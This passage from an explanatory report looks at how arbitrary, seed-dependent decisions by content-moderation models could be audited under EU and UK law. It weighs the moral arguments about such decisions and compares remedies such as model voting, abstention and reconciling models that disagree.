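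Article 40 lets independent researchers approved by a national regulator request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. With the labelled posts and code, they could train the alternative models themselves. They would have to connect unstable moderation to a systemic risk, such as harm to free expression. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. Tessa and colleagues describe unclear forms, narrow eligibility and slow replies. The detailed procedures that the Commission adopted in July 2025, shortly after they wrote, may have removed some of these obstacles.

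The Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 69, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, its officials and the experts it appoints may demand explanations of a platform's algorithms and data handling and question key staff during an inspection. Article 72 also lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and require a platform to keep documents. National regulators can demand information too, even from the audit firms, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. No article expressly requires a provider to train new models, but the Commission's experts could train them if they had the code and data.

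### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information, commission a report from an outside expert and inspect premises, though it doesn't require an annual independent audit. Ofcom can also require a service to carry out tests and generate information it doesn't yet have. On a plain reading, this power could cover new training runs if Ofcom needed the results for its online safety work and the demand was proportionate.

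As in the EU, it is harder to find a duty that the results would be relevant to. Services must apply certain parts of their terms consistently, but a platform that runs the same model on every post could claim that it already does.

### The AI Act and accuracy for individuals

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring the relevant measurement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy. In its request for technical standards, the Commission said accuracy means a system's ability to perform its task, and that statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of this. The technical documentation must also include the system's accuracy "for specific persons", and the instructions for the system's users must cover its performance for them "when appropriate".

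They conclude from this that good average accuracy is not enough. If equally accurate models split evenly over a person's case, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, so providers could use conflict ratios to meet the requirement. They recommend giving companies that use a system a tool to calculate the ratio for anyone the system assesses.

This reading of the Act is possible but not settled law, and the wording supports it less than the paper's quotations suggest. In both places the Act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", but the paper leaves out "or groups of persons". A provider could reasonably argue that separate error rates for women and men, or for different age groups, satisfy the text. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals, that their tool goes beyond the current duties of companies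 using a system, and that technical standards will determine how to measure performance in practice.

It also doesn't cover ordinary content moderation, because the duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but not the moderation of social media posts. The Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed.

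The duties are not yet in force, even for systems on the list. The EU postponed their start from August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components.

The same amendment strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole authority under the Act to supervise AI systems integrated into the largest online platforms. The new Article 75a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*,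 allows the office to order access to these systems, inspect premises, appoint outside experts and make companies keep data and documents.

An order to keep documents could preserve the logs and old model versions that a retraining audit needs. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which imposes few duties that apply to ordinary moderation models. For now, the DSA is the more promising way to get access to a platform's training pipeline.

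### What campaigners and Meta's Oversight Board propose

York and McSherry make eight recommendations for automated moderation, including that companies disclose when and how they use automation, regularly audit their systems and suppliers, and have people decide appeals. The system audits would look for bias, particularly bias affecting less widely used languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. They would not detect arbitrary decisions unless they compared several models.

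They also urge policymakers not to dictate technical and design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. A rule setting the threshold for political posts might do that. A duty to keep run logs or draw seeds from a public source wouldn't change the platform's policy, so it seems compatible with their position, although they don't discuss such duties.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into language models in October 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for public comments on subjects including how to test and audit these systems, and it plans a report with guidance for all companies. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it could be better placed than most outsiders to ask Meta to compare equally accurate prompts or training runs, though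 its announcement doesn't mention the problem of arbitrary decisions.

### Why providers limit access

Providers have good reason not to publish their labelled posts, code and the results of long searches, which are valuable to competitors. A retraining audit doesn't require publication, because the auditor can work on the provider's machines under a confidentiality agreement and take away only the conflict ratios. The public would then have to trust the auditor, whom the provider pays under the DSA, so a regulator should be able to repeat part of the work.

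Keeping complete training records can conflict with privacy. Training data contain users' posts, including some they have since deleted. If the provider erases these posts, nobody can repeat the original training run exactly, but keeping them for years in case of an audit puts users' privacy at risk. Keeping only the labels, with a random code in place of each post, poses much less risk. If few posts are missing, the auditor can also retrain on the remaining data and treat the missing posts as one more variation in the training set.

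Abusers could use some of the results to evade moderation. Weights and thresholds would let them test wordings in private until one got through. A public list of posts on which models disagree would show them where the system is weakest. Overall figures and results by topic carry little of this risk. A platform could give authors the conflict ratio of their own post only after a decision on appeal. Even then, it would need to limit the number of requests, because a spammer could submit hundreds of variants and appeal them all.

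The cost of auditing depends on how many models a platform has and how often it retrains them. By the earlier estimate, 18 runs of a model with 8 billion weights cost about $7,500. A platform with 20 such models, each retrained four times a year, would pay about $600,000 a year to audit every version. The largest platforms can afford that, but it would be a heavy expense for a small one. Auditors could reduce the cost by testing a random selection of versions or reusing saved runs. The DSA's audit duty already exempts platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

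## Whether arbitrary decisions wrong the speaker, and how platforms can reduce them

An audit can establish that the removal of a news report depended on the random seed. Writers disagree about the moral and legal question of whether this gives the journalist a complaint beyond the one they would have after any mistaken removal.

### The human rights argument

Gomez and colleagues base their case on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with 173 parties. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and permits only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting other people's rights or national security. Articles 2 and 26 require equal treatment regardless of race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. Article 14 gives everyone a right to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Gomez and colleagues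 conclude from Articles 14 and 19 together that whoever restricts speech must follow rules, and that people must be able to understand and challenge the decisions.

A judge who secretly flips a coin fails these requirements. A coin flip isn't a rule, nobody can challenge a flip they don't know about, and the treatment is unequal if the judge flips more often in cases about some groups. Gomez and colleagues argue that a removal that depends on the model's random seed has the same defects, even if it happens to be legally correct. They would not object on these grounds if 34% of decisions conflicted because of clear, explainable differences in reasoning.

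The analogy is weakest on rules, because a deployed classifier applies the same function to every post. The discrimination claim is also very broad, since Gomez and colleagues count unequal rates of arbitrariness between groups as a violation even when there is a clear explanation. Almost any classifier would fail that test, because some topics are harder to classify than others.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the covenant binds states, not companies, but argue that it reaches platforms indirectly through national laws and the UN's guiding principles for business. The covenant applies more directly when a state orders the removal. In 2022, Brazil's electoral court gave platforms one to three hours to remove content "similar" to content it had already ruled against, under threat of heavy fines. A platform might need a classifier to find similar posts that quickly, and its seed could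 then affect which speech the order suppressed.

### One arbitrary decision and many

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. Writing about hiring and lending, they consider what "arbitrary" could mean. It can't mean "not bound by rules", since an algorithm is a set of rules. If it means "unpredictable", the decision wrongs someone only if there is a further reason, such as a promise to use certain criteria. The most plausible remaining meaning is that the decision-maker chose a method that serves its own aims badly, but a lender has no duty to rejected applicants to pursue profit efficiently.

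They allow exceptions where the decision-maker has announced its criteria or where other rights are at stake, as in criminal justice. They don't discuss moderation, but both exceptions could apply to it. Platforms publish rules, so if those rules permit the news report, removing it may break a commitment to the journalist, regardless of the seed. If freedom of expression applies on a private platform, it might also be a right that requires non-arbitrary decisions.

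Creel and Hellman disagree most sharply with Gomez and colleagues about correct removals. Suppose a post does break the rules, but only half of all training runs would produce a model that would catch it. Gomez and colleagues hold that removing the post violates its author's procedural rights, while Creel and Hellman hold that the author has no complaint unless some further right is involved.

Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same system or several systems trained on similar data shut a person out of many opportunities. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that removes the news report. If ten platforms each train their own model independently, the chance that all ten remove it is about 0.1%. If all ten rent the same model, the chance is 50%. On average, five platforms remove the report in both cases, but a shared model makes it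 much more likely that all ten do.

How serious this is depends partly on how often different platforms remove the same posts, and on whether a removed speaker can reach the same audience elsewhere. Commercial services differed widely in earlier tests, which suggests that they don't yet act as one system, but shared base models could change that. A single model may effectively shut out a journalist whose readers are all on one large platform.

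### Equal totals

Gomez and colleagues argue that wrongly removing a person's content harms that person just as much even if the same model corrected an error elsewhere. Someone might object that the choice between equally accurate models makes no difference overall, because each makes the same number of mistakes. This disagreement is about whether benefits to one person can make up for a wrong to another, and measurement will not settle it.

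But the premise can be tested. Two models that each make 800 mistakes may do unequal harm if one mostly removes journalism and the other mostly leaves threats up. A platform that compared the kinds of mistakes as well as the number might find a good reason to choose one model over the other.

### Deliberate randomisation

Creel has also argued for more randomness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness concerns people's claims to a good. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. Always giving it to the first patient ignores the second's claim, which is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance.

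Jain and colleagues limit the argument to scarce goods and exclude criminal trials, because each defendant's guilt doesn't depend on anyone else's. Most moderation resembles a trial in this respect. Whether the news report breaks a rule doesn't depend on other posts, and a platform can leave up any number of posts.

A platform that receives 1,000 appeals but can review only 250 could adapt a method that Jain and colleagues tested on Swiss unemployment records. They trained 11 models on random samples of the data to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year. A support programme had places for a quarter of the people, and anyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got one. A lottery allocated the remaining places, giving people a better chance if more models had ranked them that high. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, yet the share of all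 places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

Creel and Hellman propose using chance differently, by keeping several good models and picking one at random for each decision. This would make it less likely that every platform removes the same report, but it would also help spammers. If 90% of the models remove a spam message, someone who posts ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

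Human moderators already disagree with one another, but that may not provide enough variety. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that even trained judges disagree with their colleagues and with their own past decisions, but they reject this as a substitute for a designed lottery because social biases can concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. It would help to know how often two human reviewers disagree on the same posts that two models disagree on. Existing comparisons with annotators don't settle this.

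### Choosing a model for a reason

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see an opportunity in having many equally accurate models, because a developer can choose the fairest or most robust one without losing accuracy. They argue that American lending rules already encourage lenders to choose the fairer model, because a lender can be liable for a model that disadvantages a protected group if another would meet its business needs with less disparity.

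Moderation developers have this opportunity too, because Baldini and colleagues found that changing the seed can change the gap in error rates between groups of posts while accuracy stays almost the same. A developer who trained several versions and chose the one with the smallest gap would have a reason for the choice. The developer should then check the gap on new posts, since the smallest gap among 20 versions is partly due to luck.

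This makes the choice of model less arbitrary, but the removal of the news report might still have nothing to do with the gap. Black and colleagues recognise this problem and ask why someone should face an adverse decision when an equally accurate model would have treated them better. They also report the legal scholar Kim's reply that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one.

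They call a choice random when someone deliberately leaves it to chance, and arbitrary when nobody has considered it. By these definitions, a provider makes an arbitrary choice if it never compares its training runs, and a random one if it publicly draws a seed for a stated reason.

### What people think of it

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 American adults. Each person considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or removing fake online reviews. They rated the system's fairness, learned that a second, equally good model disagreed with it on some cases, and rated it again.

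The average rating did not change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while agreement that using the system was appropriate rose by 0.13.

Participants had much clearer preferences about what to do when the models disagree. When Meyer and colleagues offered them pairs of solutions, they chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random decision in only 27.9%. They generally disliked keeping the original model's decision, which is standard practice, but usually preferred it to a random one. They chose training a more complex model more often than would be expected by chance.

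These results don't show that people would accept an arbitrary removal of their own post. No participant learned that the models disagreed about them personally, and Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would have lowered the ratings. Only about 45 people considered each use, and removing fake reviews is very different from removing journalism. Participants' dislike of random decisions still gives reason for caution to platforms that might adopt Creel and Hellman's proposal.

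### Voting among several models

Greater accuracy alone may not make decisions less arbitrary. Black and colleagues explain that models would converge if they came close to the best possible predictions, but more flexible models can be both more accurate and more sensitive to random choices in training.

A more direct remedy is to train several models and take a majority vote. Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson developed a version called selective ensembles, which gives no answer if the vote is too close. The table shows how often two separately trained systems that use a plain majority vote would disagree on a post, calculated from the share of training runs that remove it.

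| Share of runs that remove the post | One model | Vote of 5 models | Vote of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.7% | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 42% | 27% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting removes most of the disagreement when only a few models dissent, and none when they split evenly. Its value therefore depends on how the models divide over each post, which Gomez and colleagues did not report. For their ToxiGen models, a vote of five would cut overall pairwise disagreement from 8.3% to about 1.5% if every contested post divided the models in the same proportion. It would cut it only to about 7% if some contested posts split the models almost evenly and the rest had a single dissenter.

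Having five models vote also takes about five times as much computing per post. A platform could train one model to imitate the vote, but that model's decisions could also depend on its own seed. Meyer and colleagues add that combining models can hide their disagreement, which makes a decision harder to challenge. A platform that uses voting should therefore save each model's vote.

### Abstaining when the models split

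*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, by Cooper, Lee and colleagues, adds the option of not deciding. Their method trains many models, usually 101, each on a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement. A post's self-consistency is the share of model pairs that agree on it. If this share reaches a chosen threshold, the system follows the majority. Otherwise it abstains, and someone has to decide in another way.

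With Cooper and colleagues' example threshold of 0.75, only one of the three posts in the invented audit described earlier would go to a reviewer. That post is the news report, which 9 of 20 models remove, giving it a self-consistency of 0.48. The veiled insult, which 18 remove, scores 0.81, and the friendly use of a slur, which all 20 remove, scores 1, so both would come down automatically.

On an older set of American census records, individual models predicted income with an error rate of 17.3%. The rate was about 8% on the cases the system decided and close to 40% on those where it abstained. But the system abstained more often for men (28.4%) than for women (11.2%).

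Cooper and colleagues also tested a version in which each voter is itself a majority vote of many models. These voters agree more often, so the system abstained for only 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women, but its error on the cases it decided rose to 14%. Choosing between the versions mostly means trading more human work for fewer mistakes.

On most of the datasets studied, gaps in error rates between groups were close to zero after accounting for disagreement among models. This complicates the case for picking the fairest single model, because a large gap may come from an unlucky training run. But abstaining doesn't always narrow a gap. On New York mortgage data, the share of positive cases the system missed fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

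All these tests used tables of personal records, not posts. A similar system for posts could abstain only where the models disagree, so the earlier toxicity results give an upper limit on how often it might abstain. For the numbers of models compared there, that limit would be 34.2% on the difficult test posts and 4.7% on the more familiar Wikipedia comments.

### Reconciling models that disagree

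Another approach uses disagreement between models to find and correct mistakes. Aaron Roth and colleagues observed in 2023 that if two models give substantially different probabilities for a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group on average. Labelled examples can show which one is wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) turned this idea into a practical method.

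They find the pairs of models that disagree most on a labelled validation set. For each pair, they collect the cases on which one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set margin, and identify the model that fits the labels worse. They then shift that model's probabilities on those cases by

z = λ(y − f) + (1 − λ)(c − f)

Here f is the model's average probability on the cases, y is the share with a positive label, c is the average probability across all the models, and λ is the weight given to the labels. Suppose the worse model gives a group of posts an average probability of 0.80 of breaking the rules, the average across all the models is 0.60, and annotators found violations in half of the posts. With λ at 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × (−0.20), or −0.25, so the worse model's average falls to 0.55. Haghighat and colleagues keep a correction only if it improves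 the fit to the labels by a set amount, then apply it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

On four datasets about income, reoffending, moving house and travel time, this cut disagreement among 25 models by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% compared with averaging the models. Disagreement here means a gap of more than 0.05 between two probabilities, which may not change the decision. The figures also cover agreement within only one group of 25 models, so they don't show whether a second group would produce the same answers.

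The method needs enough labelled posts of each kind. If a validation set contains only four news reports that quote slurs, it provides almost no data for correcting the models on such reports.

### Stable decisions that are wrong

Models can agree because they share a mistake. Haghighat and colleagues found that reconciling models' predictions almost eliminated disagreement, but shrank the average gap between those predictions and the outcomes of similar labelled cases by only 1% to 5%. They therefore tested a further step, local patching, which corrects a model when it errs in the same direction on most of the labelled cases similar to a new one. Used alone, local patching shrank the gap by 6% to 14%, but it lowered accuracy on all four datasets.

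Neither step helps if the labels are wrong. Wrong labels may be why all 20 models remove the friendly use of a slur. A vote still removes the post, self-consistency is perfect, and there is no conflict for reconciliation to correct. The platform has to find such mistakes in other ways, such as appeals, label checks by people who know the community, or black-box tests with correctly labelled posts.

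Cleaning the data could make things worse. Haghighat and colleagues also tested a step that reverses a training label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. If annotators correctly labelled a few news reports as acceptable but the models confidently flag them, this step would relabel the reports as violations. The retrained models would then agree with each other more, but journalists would be worse off.

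### What the remedies would do to review workloads

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts. All training runs agree on 9,500 of them, a tenth of runs remove another 300, and half of runs remove the last 200. The table shows the expected results for three systems. The threshold for abstaining is a self-consistency of 0.75.

| System | Automatic decisions that retraining would reverse | Posts sent to people |
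|---|---|---|
| One model | 154 | 0 |
| Vote of 15 models | 100 | 0 |
| Vote of 15 models with abstention | almost none | 254 |

Reconciliation would not send posts to reviewers either, but people would have to label the validation posts and update the labels as the rules and the language change.

At the same rates, a platform with 10 million posts a day would have to review about 254,000 a day. Meyer and colleagues doubt that human review can scale when models disagree often, and suggest first reducing the disagreement with better or combined models. Earlier tests by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few extra models may provide most of the benefit. Reviewers also disagree, so if only one person reviews a post, the decision may depend on who is on duty instead of on the seed. Having a second person check each reviewed post would double the work.

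The platform also has to decide what happens to a post while it awaits review. If the news report stays down for two days, the journalist may gain little from winning the review, but leaving every disputed post up would also leave up some threats and abuse.

A platform that mainly wants to protect speakers could run one model on every post and the other 14 only on posts that the first would remove. If the first model flags 3% of posts, this adds 42% to the computation instead of 1,400%. In the example, people would review about 112 posts instead of 254. The system would still miss violations that the first model happened not to flag.
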